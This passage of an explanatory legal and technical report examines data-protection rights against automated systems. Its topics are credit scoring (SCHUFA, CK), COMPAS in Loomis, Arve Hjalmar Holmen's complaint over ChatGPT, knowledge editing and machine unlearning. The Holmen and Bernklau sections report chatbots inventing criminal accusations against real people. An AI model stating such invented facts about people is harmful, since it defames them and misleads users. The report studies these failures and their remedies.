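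The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 decision, thought that the company had done enough. CK went to another court, whose expert drew up a list of what she should receive:

- the personal data that the company had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let her test the answer, the expert also wanted the company to hand over the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

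The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to one's data, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if the processing is complex. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either.

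For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a simpler explanation, one that tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*. The refused applicant could ask what would have happened if she had lived at her address for longer and everything else had stayed the same. With eight years at the address, the formula gives a *z* of 1.4 and a probability of 80.2%, so the bank would have lent to her.

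That answer is true, but she would also have passed without the missed payment, at 85.8%. With no loan applications she would have reached only 76.9%, which is still too low. If the company mentions only the address, she learns nothing about the missed payment, the one detail she could have shown to be false. A useful explanation would cover each input that could have changed the result. She is also entitled to see the inputs themselves under a separate part of Article 15.

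CK's case shows the weakness of relying on the company's word, because what it told her did not match the assessment that led to the refusal. The CJEU said that the company must explain the difference, but it did not give her an automatic right to the formula or other people's scores, without which she cannot recalculate her own score. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because national law may not decide in advance how to balance the person's right of access against the company's interests.

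This is an advance on Houston, where the judge did not make SAS reveal its secrets. An authority can check a score against the formula on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see the formula. But the process is slow, and CK was still in court over a €10 contract more than five years after the 2019 decision.

### The group and the person

Even when every input is correct and the company has explained them all, the applicant can still object that she is unlike the people she is being compared with. The CJEU described SCHUFA's method as assuming that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics. If the three-input formula fits well, about 69 of every 100 past borrowers with one missed payment, two years at their address and two applications repaid their loans. The bank cannot tell from that figure whether she will repay hers.

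Suppose the bank's records also show that, among borrowers who match her on all three details, 88% of those who missed the payment while in hospital repaid, as did 60% of the self-employed. She belongs to both groups. The rates of 69%, 88% and 60% are all accurate, but only the 88% rate would get her the loan. Statisticians and philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. A person falls into many groups with different rates, and the data alone do not determine which group to use.

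A narrow group, here self-employed people who were in hospital, resembles the applicant more closely than a broad one, but it is smaller, so its rate is less reliable. The standard error of a rate *p* in a group of *N* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a rate of 69%, that is about half a percentage point among 10,000 borrowers and about 9 points among 25. The narrowest possible group contains only the applicant, and nobody yet knows whether she will repay this loan. Somebody has to choose between a group that is more like her and one that is large enough to give a reliable rate.

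As with the district's average income, there is nothing here to rectify, and her own later conduct can't show whether the score was accurate either. If the bank lent to her and she repaid, that would not show the 69% was wrong, since most people with that score repay. Testing the score means checking whether about 69% of all the people who scored about 69% repaid. That takes many people's records, as does statistical proof of discrimination, so it is more realistic for an authority or a group of claimants than for one applicant.

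Legislators can still forbid scoring anyone by certain groupings. The German provision in the SCHUFA case allows scoring only with data that are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and forbids scores based on addresses alone. A newcomer scored only on her neighbours' average income would have grounds for a challenge under that rule.

### Group data and a prison sentence

American judges faced the same question, with more at stake, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 by comparing a defendant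 with a group of similar people. He scored high on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his record on supervision and the risk assessment.

Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process because he could not check them and because they judged him as a member of a group. His difficulty in checking them was much the same as a credit applicant's. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as how often police had arrested him, and he could correct any that were wrong. But the developer, Northpointe, kept the weights secret, so he could not work out how a different answer would have changed his score. The court thought that access to the answers and the scores was enough, as long as sentencing judges knew what had not been disclosed.

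On the second point, the court accepted the premise of his argument. Northpointe's guide described risk assessment as predicting the behaviour of groups, and the state's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. The choice of group was also open to question, because COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample and nobody had completed a study of how well it worked for people in Wisconsin. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. A Californian study in 2007 found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while another in 2010 found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not.

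The court nevertheless upheld the sentence. A judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other information, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the determining factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report must carry written warnings, including that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score.

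That assurance is hard to test. A score that never tips a close case is of little use, but one that does may break the rule, because it determines the outcome. Only the judge could know whether the score tipped the balance, and even the judge may not. The CJEU's test in the SCHUFA case has the same difficulty, since it depends on how strongly a lender draws on a score. But Wisconsin made low reliance a condition of using the score, while in Europe low reliance can take the score outside Article 22.

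### Do human assessors treat people as individuals?

The case for individual judgement is that people should answer for what they have done, and that a formula ignores any fact its designers left out. A loan officer who hears about the hospital stay can see that the missed payment is weak evidence of the applicant's habits, but the three-input formula cannot take the stay into account. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, made the moral argument when he warned that sentencing people on their education, social background or neighbourhood could undermine "individualized justice". One of the concurring justices in *Loomis* quoted his warning.

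But the loan officer who discounts a payment missed in hospital is also generalising, from experience of other people or from assumptions about them. The trial judge who thought Loomis's record on supervision made him likely to reoffend was likewise reasoning from what usually happens with such records. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar point when it observed that many decisions in criminal justice rest on a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice, with no tested facts. It had earlier warned judges about conclusions that merely "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment".

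A formula also gives an applicant more to contest than human reasoning does, provided that somebody outside the company can inspect it. The company can rerun a score with one input changed and report exactly what happens. A loan officer may sincerely but wrongly say that the applicant's accent or address made no difference, and nobody can rerun the interview to check.

The reply weakens the claim that people avoid judging by groups, but people are still needed. A person can notice that an unusual fact matters and ask for more information, which helps most when the formula puts someone in a group that fits them badly. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools do not consider, and encouraged them to override the result. Human review under Article 22 could also catch such circumstances, but only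 if the reviewer can change the outcome and does not simply read the score back to the applicant.

### The law in late 2026

Article 22 may change. On 20 November 2025, the European Commission sent the member states a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, draft, June 2026). One amendment would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in credit, employment and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

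The member states' first compromise draft appears to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so negotiations could still change any part of the package. Until they finish, the current wording of Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it still apply.

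Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the article can help when a lender considers a score without drawing strongly on it. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one.

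The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system. This raises the same problem the CJEU identified in the SCHUFA case, because a bank that buys its scores may not know how the seller calculated them. The bank can explain how the score affected its decision, but may not be able to say what would have changed the score.

It is also uncertain whether people can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing some of the AI Act's deadlines took effect in July, as Cornelißen notes. The amendments delay the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that those rules define as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it is postponed too.

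## Correcting a false biography: Arve Hjalmar Holmen and ChatGPT

ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as a child murderer. He wanted a correction like the one available to a credit applicant whose file lists somebody else's debt, who can have the entry corrected and get a new score. In Holmen's case, there may never have been an entry to correct. He complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 and was still waiting for a decision in late November 2026.

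### The answer and the complaint

In August 2024 Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. The answer described him as a father in Trondheim whose two sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020. According to the answer, a court convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

ChatGPT's story about Holmen was false. noyb (2025), a digital rights organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf that describes him as a private person whom nobody has ever accused of a crime. But the story got some personal details right: his home town is Trondheim, he has three sons, and the age gap it gave between the sons was close to a real one. Holmen had written to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and received a template reply.

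noyb relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, under which controllers must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Unlike the right to rectification in Article 16, this duty applies even if nobody makes a request. noyb asked the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and to "fine-tune" its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

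Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, which generally has one national regulator take the lead on a company that operates in several countries. For OpenAI that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI decides in the United States how ChatGPT works, and that its Dublin office had few staff, mostly in sales. But by 30 June 2025 the Irish commission was the lead authority, according to noyb's case log.

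### The wrong date of birth

noyb had already complained about OpenAI in April 2024, to the Austrian authority, because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date of birth, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), saying that this was impossible, even though a fact with one right answer looks easy to rectify. OpenAI could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also did not tell him which data it held or where they came from.

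The Austrian authority tried to mediate, and in September 2024 concluded that the case was not its responsibility alone. By January 2025 the complaint was with a unit of the Irish commission, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* shows that it was still pending in autumn 2026, two years and five months after Schrems filed it.

Few people have got further than Holmen. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over ChatGPT's launch, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted that no other European authority had issued a final decision about the launch period. Informal pressure worked faster. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and gave people a way to opt out of training.

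### How a model can produce a biography without a record

A language model generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the question and everything it has written so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer to a question *q* is therefore a product:

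P(answer) = P(word 1 | *q*) × P(word 2 | *q*, word 1) × P(word 3 | *q*, words 1 and 2) × …

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. OpenAI has not published an analysis of Holmen's answer, but a plausible reconstruction goes like this:

1. Texts that explain who somebody is are mostly about people with some claim to fame. The question therefore makes a phrase like "gained attention" likely, even for someone unknown.
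2. The name looks Norwegian, so words such as "Norwegian" and the names of Norwegian towns become more likely.
3. Once the answer contains "a tragic event", words from crime reports and obituaries follow easily.
4. After a murder conviction in Norway, "21 years" is a likely sentence, because it is the maximum penalty mentioned in the answer itself and in reports of real cases.

The model chooses each word to fit the words before it, so it can produce the false story without storing any sentence about Holmen. If the answer involved ten such choices, each with a 30% chance of coming out the same way, the chance of getting exactly the same story again would be 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. This fits what noyb told the BBC, which was that Holmen also entered his brother's name that day and that ChatGPT produced several different stories, all wrong.

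The correct details are harder to explain. They may have come from text about Holmen that the model had memorised, or from something he had typed earlier. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledged that his previous searches could have influenced the answer. Coincidence is also possible. Suppose that stories of this kind name Trondheim one time in ten and give the father three sons one time in thirty. Both details would then be right for a man like Holmen in about one answer in 300. If 10,000 such men asked about themselves, about 33 would see a match this close, and they would be the most likely to complain. Only OpenAI could investigate which explanation is right, and noyb says the company doesn't answer requests for access to personal data.

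False statements about people do sometimes come from real text. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) uses Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as its main example. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot chatbot described him as a child abuser and a fraudster, attributing to him crimes from cases he had covered. His name appeared alongside those crimes in his articles, but the chatbot gave him the wrong role. Even here, correcting the articles would not help, because they were accurate.

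### Web search and name filters

The false story about Holmen stopped appearing after OpenAI gave ChatGPT web search. The system now looks up pages about a person and adds their text to the prompt, so the model can draw on more than its weights. Search does not change the weights, so the same model could still produce the story without it. Search helps least when there is little information about a private person, or when the pages are wrong or about someone else with the same name. Copilot accused Bernklau even though it was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine.

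An output filter, a rule outside the model's weights that blocks certain answers, is more direct. After Bernklau's case became known, Copilot's filter blocked his name altogether. That removed the accusations, but it also stopped readers and possible employers from finding his journalism through the chatbot. Magnussen and Böhme argue that blocking a name like this also takes away a person's control over how others see them.

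A filter matches text, so it affects everyone with the same name. Magnussen and Böhme give the example of the actor Michael Jordan, who was born in Santa Ana. A model may say he was born in Brooklyn, the birthplace of the basketball player of the same name. Blocking the name would prevent answers about both men. Blocking only "Michael Jordan" together with "Brooklyn" would leave most answers unaffected, but would suppress a true statement about the basketball player.

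Narrow filters can also easily miss the same claim in different words. One that blocked Holmen's name next to "murder" would miss "killed his sons", and it would also block accurate news reports about his complaint. OpenAI offers a form for requesting the removal of personal data, but The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* predicted that it would limit the damage without solving the problem.

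### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the repair that noyb asked for, means continuing to train the model on a small set of chosen examples. OpenAI could train it to answer questions about Holmen with a correct biography or to reply that it has no information. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, including some that affect answers about other people.

A correct biography would also reduce Holmen's privacy, because OpenAI would have to collect facts about a private man's life and make them available to anyone who asks. The answer "I don't have information about this person" would be accurate without revealing anything about him.

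Developers could train this response for everyone instead of waiting for complaints. Magnussen and Böhme suggest fine-tuning models to decline questions about people who are not famous, or penalising wrong answers about people more heavily in training. This would probably have helped Holmen more than any individual correction, because he could not have requested one before seeing the story. But a cautious model would also refuse some questions it could have answered correctly.

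### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact without retraining the model. In the most common approach, researchers find the place in the model with the strongest influence on a particular answer and alter the weights there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain it with the example "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", which a model completes with "French". To change the answer to "English", an editor would do the following:

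1. Find the word that matters most for the answer, which is usually the last part of the person's name, here "Darrieux", and the layer of the network where changing it has the greatest effect. Inside the model, this word is represented by a list of numbers, *k*.
2. Search for the list of numbers, *m*, which that layer would have to output for the model to answer "English".
3. The layer multiplies *k* by a table of weights, W. Add a small change Δ to the table so that (W + Δ)*k* comes out as close as possible to *m*.

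The simplest solution to the last step is

Δ = (*m* − W*k*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k*),

where *k*·*k* means multiplying each number in *k* by itself and adding up the results. The formula also shows how an edit can affect somebody else. If another person's name is represented by the list *k*′, the edit changes the layer's output for that person by (*m* − W*k*) × (*k*·*k*′)/(*k*·*k*).

Suppose *k* is (3, 4). For someone with a similar representation, (4, 3), the fraction is 24/25, so they get 96% of the change intended for Darrieux. For someone represented by (4, −3), the fraction is zero, so the edit doesn't affect them. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and real methods add a penalty for changing a sample of other answers. The penalty reduces side effects but can't rule them out for every fact outside the sample.

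These methods have done badly in recent tests. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a small reasoning model and checked whether it gave the new answers and still answered unrelated questions. Before any edits, the model scored only 15.5 out of 100 on the unrelated questions. The table shows its scores after one edit and after a long series of edits.

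| Method | New fact, one edit | New fact, many edits | Unrelated questions, one edit | Unrelated questions, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (edits weights) | 36 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit (edits weights) | 43 | 46 | 13.5 | 8 |
| FT-L (limited fine-tuning) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SCR (separate store of facts) | 85 | 90 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit, the most robust of the weight-editing methods, still failed to insert the new fact more than half the time, and after many edits the model's score on unrelated questions had fallen by about half. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit left the model's mathematical reasoning almost intact, whereas ROME reduced it to nearly zero. Each correction made for someone else could therefore damage the model's answers about Holmen. *KLOD* (2026) links this kind of damage to small shifts in the probabilities of other words, which can add up over many edits.

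Liu and colleagues tested whether edited models had learned a fact or only a link between a name and a word. A version of Meta's Llama 3 gave the new answer 95.6% of the time after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit. It also gave that answer 73.1% of the time when the prompt ended in "is not", so it would complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the researchers instead inserted negative statements, such as "is not English", the model still gave the negated answer to the positive prompt 83.0% of the time. Inserting "Holmen is not a murderer" could therefore strengthen the link between his name and the crime.

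The size of this effect depends on the data. On another set of facts, the figures were 65.4% for the normal question, 4.2% for the negated question and 36.2% after a negative edit. Both studies used open models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, so they can't show how OpenAI's models would respond. A more basic problem in Holmen's case is that editing replaces an old answer with a new one, and if ChatGPT produced a different story each time, there is no particular answer to replace. His story also involved several people and events, and Ren and colleagues found that most weight-editing methods struggled with events even after a single edit.

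SCR, the method that worked best, keeps corrected facts as text in a separate store instead of changing the model's weights. When a question comes in, it finds the relevant facts and adds them to the prompt, which makes each answer take longer. An entry in the store can be rectified like a row in a database. For someone like Holmen, however, the company would first have to create a record about him to correct.

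### Is an invented statement personal data?

The right to accuracy applies only to personal data. The French regulator accepts that a false output can be personal data, but would assess borderline outputs, such as fiction that happens to contain a real name, case by case.

In October 2026, Jansen and fellow lawyer Per Meyerdierks proposed in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. They treat hallucinations, false statements that a model generates, as new content rather than copies of errors in the training data.

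Their distinction seems right for Holmen's case, and it favours him. The answer gave his full name and real home town, responded to a question about who he was, and read like a news summary. The same words would be treated differently in a short story that a user had asked for. Under this kind of test, Holmen also would not need to prove that the model had any data about him, which he could not have done.

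### Does accuracy apply to the output or to the model?

noyb says it applies to both. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues that companies may not "hide" false information from users while still processing it internally. On this view, neither web search nor a filter is enough. noyb adds that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default, so the false story could have become part of later training data, and that only retraining the whole model would make its removal certain.

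Hamburg's data protection authority takes a narrower view. According to guidance quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, people's data rights do not apply to a language model itself, but a company must fulfil those rights when its system processes personal data, particularly in its outputs.

Hamburg's approach fits an invented story better. If the training data never included anything about Holmen, retraining without his data would produce much the same model, which could invent the same kind of story. noyb's concern is stronger where the model has memorised something false, or where the saved conversation could be used in the next round of training. The conversation is an ordinary record that OpenAI can find and delete, and according to noyb's complaint it still existed in March 2025.

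Applying accuracy to outputs is difficult because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose ChatGPT accuses Holmen in one answer out of 1,000. A regulator who asked the question 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no accusation (0.999^100). It would take about 3,000 answers without an accusation to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, and a differently worded question might have a higher rate. An authority can run that many tests, but a person with a chat window realistically can't.

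### Is a disclaimer enough?

ChatGPT shows users the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI's terms also warn that its output may not accurately reflect real people or facts. Joakim Söderberg, another noyb lawyer, replied that a company can't spread false information and then add that it may not be true. Instead of relying on the notice, OpenAI told the BBC that it was still reviewing the complaint, was working to reduce hallucinations, and had since added online search to the version Holmen used.

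Accuracy under Article 5 depends on what the data are for, so the best argument for OpenAI is that a tool that generates likely text serves many purposes for which truth doesn't matter. Christakis argues in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* that the conventional duty of accuracy may be neither feasible nor appropriate for language models, and points to the British regulator's approach of tying accuracy to purpose.

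This helps with a poem or a draft story, but much less with a question about who somebody is, because the person asking wants to know the answer and OpenAI now offers ChatGPT as a way of searching for information. A general warning also does not help readers tell which sentence to doubt, especially when the sentences around it are correct.

The notice might count for more under American defamation law. In *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025), the lawyer JD Harriman says that a defence would begin by asking whether people should believe that an AI's statement is a fact. He adds that OpenAI communicated the answer only to Holmen, and that Holmen would have to prove harm. The GDPR's duty of accuracy has no such conditions, so Holmen can complain about an accusation that no one else has read or believed.

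## Deleting one person from a trained model

Many people have posts, photographs or medical records in the data used to train AI models, and some want them removed. A developer that still has the training dataset can respond to an erasure request by deleting the person's entries from it. Whether that person can also demand a change to the trained model depends on whether its weights contain personal data, and European regulators disagree about that.

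### Do weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in 2024 that language models do not contain personal data. As Nolte and colleagues summarise its argument, training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, so a model learns only correlations between words or pieces of words. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregated results.

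The European Data Protection Board, the EU body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR, warned in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information from that data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. Regulators have to examine each model, and can treat it as anonymous only if nobody could extract personal data from it by reasonable means and its outputs do not relate to the people whose data trained it.

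What counts as reasonable depends on how much time and money extraction takes and on the state of technology, including likely advances. A model could therefore be anonymous at release and stop being anonymous when somebody finds a faster or less expensive attack, even though its weights have not changed.

Nolte and colleagues go further than the Board and argue that some language models are personal data. They point out that the GDPR covers information in any format, including JPEG files, which no human can read directly. Unlike a statistical report, a model can also produce information about someone when a user types in their name. A model's frequent mistakes do not rule this out, because inaccurate information can also be personal data.

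The researchers also ran an experiment with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights. The model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After they edited its weights, it answered "Macron", and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. They conclude that the weights stored the fact. The experiment is weaker evidence than their legal arguments, because the edited model still answered "Trump" when they worded the question differently, and because an American president appears in the training data far more often than almost anyone else.

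The comparison with statistics fits the many contributors whose text left no recoverable trace, but not people whose details a user can retrieve. For example, the same weights can be personal data about a prime minister and contain nothing about the prime minister's neighbour. The French regulator, CNIL, follows the Board and says that language models trained on public sources generally are not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

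If a model's weights contain personal data, anyone who downloads, stores, adapts or shares them is processing that data and needs a legal basis under the GDPR for each activity.

### Getting training data back out

Under the Board's test, much depends on how easily someone can extract training data. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. For a model trained on ten trillion words, that would be between ten billion and one trillion words. The estimates vary so much partly because memorisation increases with the size of the model and the length of the passage a tester uses as a prompt.

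The strongest recent evidence concerns published works. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that researchers can extract exact or nearly exact text of some copyrighted works from some language models. They treat this as evidence that the weights encode those works in some form.

Finding out whether a model has memorised one private person's information is harder. The most mature technique for language models is an audit with "canaries", in which a developer inserts invented pieces of information into the training data and later tests how many the model reveals. If it reveals 20 of 1,000 canaries, the developer knows that about 2% of such entries are at risk, but a contributor still doesn't know whether theirs is one of them. Grasshoff and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on how testers design the canaries and the prompts. Only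 someone who controls the training can run such an audit, so a company that bought or downloaded the model can't.

CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that developers test whether a model has memorised a particular person's data. The person supplies prompts that they think reveal their data, or a text about them that was probably in the training data. The developer gives the model the beginning of the text and checks whether the model continues it correctly. If the developer finds nothing, CNIL advises telling the person that the model may still have memorised their data.

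### The same question in copyright law

Courts have also disagreed, in copyright cases, about whether a model contains its training data. A Munich court found that ChatGPT's memorised song lyrics infringed copyright, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the High Court of England and Wales found that an image generator's weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy, *Lost in (incidental) memorization* reports. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to look at function, and to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract.

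In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar discussed trained models in his opinion on *Like Company v Google*, a case about a Hungarian publisher's complaint over Google's Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General advises the EU's Court of Justice before it rules, but the opinion does not bind the judges. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses "the trained model in itself" under a heading which states that training involves acts of reproduction. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and he described some of his views on such matters as provisional. He also thought that EU law generally allows developers to train on protected works under an exception for text and data mining, according to a press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el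 Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

The parallel with copyright is useful but imperfect. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so a chatbot that gives only the facts of a news article may not infringe it. Data protection covers the facts themselves, so it can still apply when a model reveals someone's illness in entirely new words.

### What exact deletion means

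Computer scientists call the removal of data from a trained model *machine unlearning*. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, use a standard definition of its strictest form, exact unlearning:

A(D \ {z}) =_d R(D, A(D), z)

- D is the training dataset, and z is the record to delete.
- A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model trained on everything.
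- D \ {z} is the dataset without z, so the left-hand side is a model trained without that record.
- R is the unlearning procedure. It starts from the dataset, the existing model and the record, and produces a new model.
- =_d means "has the same probability distribution as".

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Suppose that training without a woman's record would produce model X 70% of the time and model Y 30% of the time. The unlearning procedure must then produce X and Y at the same rates. A procedure that always produced X would fail, even though training without her could produce X. Checking a deletion therefore requires examining the procedure, not just one finished model.

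Exact unlearning removes only the effect of a person's own record, so the model can still learn the same facts about that person from other people's text.

### Retraining

The simplest way to meet the definition is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. CNIL calls retraining the most effective technique, and it works for any kind of model if the developer has kept the training data.

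Cost is the obstacle to retraining a model without one person's data. Nolte and colleagues note that the energy alone for training a large language model can cost several million dollars. CNIL allows developers to retrain periodically and handle many requests at once. If one retraining costs $5 million and covers 1,000 requests, each deletion costs $5,000. If the next retraining would miss the GDPR's deadline, CNIL suggests using output filters in the meantime.

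### Splitting the training data

In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues published a cheaper exact method called SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer divides the data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. Each model learns only from its own shard.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
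4. To answer a question, all the models vote or the developer averages their answers.
5. When someone asks for deletion, the developer finds their shard, goes back to the copy saved before their slice, and repeats the training from there without their record.

With 20 shards, one deletion affects a twentieth of the system. If each shard has ten slices that take equal computation to train, the developer has to repeat 5.5 of them on average. The deletion therefore takes an average of 1/20 × 5.5/10, or 2.75%, of the computation needed for a full retraining.

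The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If *k* records are spread at random over S shards, the expected number of shards that the developer has to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^*k*).

If records are spread at random across 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining one shard. Deleting 20 records means retraining about 13 shards on average, and deleting 100 means retraining 19.9, which is practically a full retraining. Batching deletion requests, which makes ordinary retraining affordable, therefore removes most of the benefit of sharding.

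The same formula applies to one person with many records. Someone who appears on 20 web pages would have text in about 13 of the 20 shards, unless the developer had sorted the data by person in advance. Sorting it that way would require identifying everyone in the dataset, which data protection law otherwise discourages.

Sharding also tends to make each model less accurate, because each learns from less data, and a developer cannot apply it to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Nolte and colleagues say that adopting such methods would require redesigning the whole process of building a model.

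The guarantee also assumes that people decide to leave without having seen how the model responded to earlier deletions. According to Cianfarani and Cohen, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2021 that SISA's guarantee fails otherwise. Suppose a developer assigns four people to two shards by tossing a coin for each, and publishes both models. People can tell from the models' answers that two of the four are in the first shard, and those two ask to leave, which empties it. If the developer had started afresh with the other two people, the coin tosses would have left that shard empty only a quarter of the time. The result no longer has the distribution that the definition requires, although the developer followed the method correctly. Gupta and colleagues also found a way to repair such guarantees with differential privacy.

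### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead of repeating the training. Cianfarani and Cohen tested two of them. *Relabelling* continues training the model on the full dataset, but with random labels on the records to delete, so that a photograph of a cat might be labelled "lorry". *SCRUB* trains a new model to imitate the old one, except on the records to delete.

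These methods take far less computation than retraining, but they suppress the data's influence without guaranteeing its removal. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, they may leave traces, and there is no standard way to check for them. Unlearned models also usually perform worse than retrained ones, and their performance can deteriorate exponentially as more data is removed. This may harm some groups of people more than others, which would conflict with the GDPR's principle of fairness. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to remain accurate, which gives their providers another reason to hesitate.

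An unlearned model can also be suspiciously accurate. In one of Cianfarani and Cohen's tests, a model trained from scratch without 9,000 of its 25,000 images was several percentage points less accurate than the original. After SCRUB processed what should have been the same deletions, accuracy did not appear to fall. Exact unlearning would have produced a model as inaccurate as the retrained one, so SCRUB may have kept something it should have removed. The extra training that SCRUB involves could also explain the result, and the researchers favour that explanation for an early rise in accuracy.

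### What the change gives away

Deletion can expose the person who asked for it, just as comparing two averages revealed the high earner's income. If the old version of a model completes a phone number correctly and the new one does not, an observer learns that the number was in the training data and that somebody wanted it removed.

Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers who could query a model before and after deletion were better at working out whether a particular record was in the training data (*membership inference*). In other studies, attackers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. Exact methods have this problem too, because the leak comes from the difference between the two models, not from a fault in the second. Deleting many people's data at once makes it harder to attribute the difference to any one person, but each person has to wait longer.

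Deleting one person's data can also leave other people more exposed. According to Cianfarani and Cohen, Carlini and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference and found that previously safer records became vulnerable in their place.

### What a person can demand

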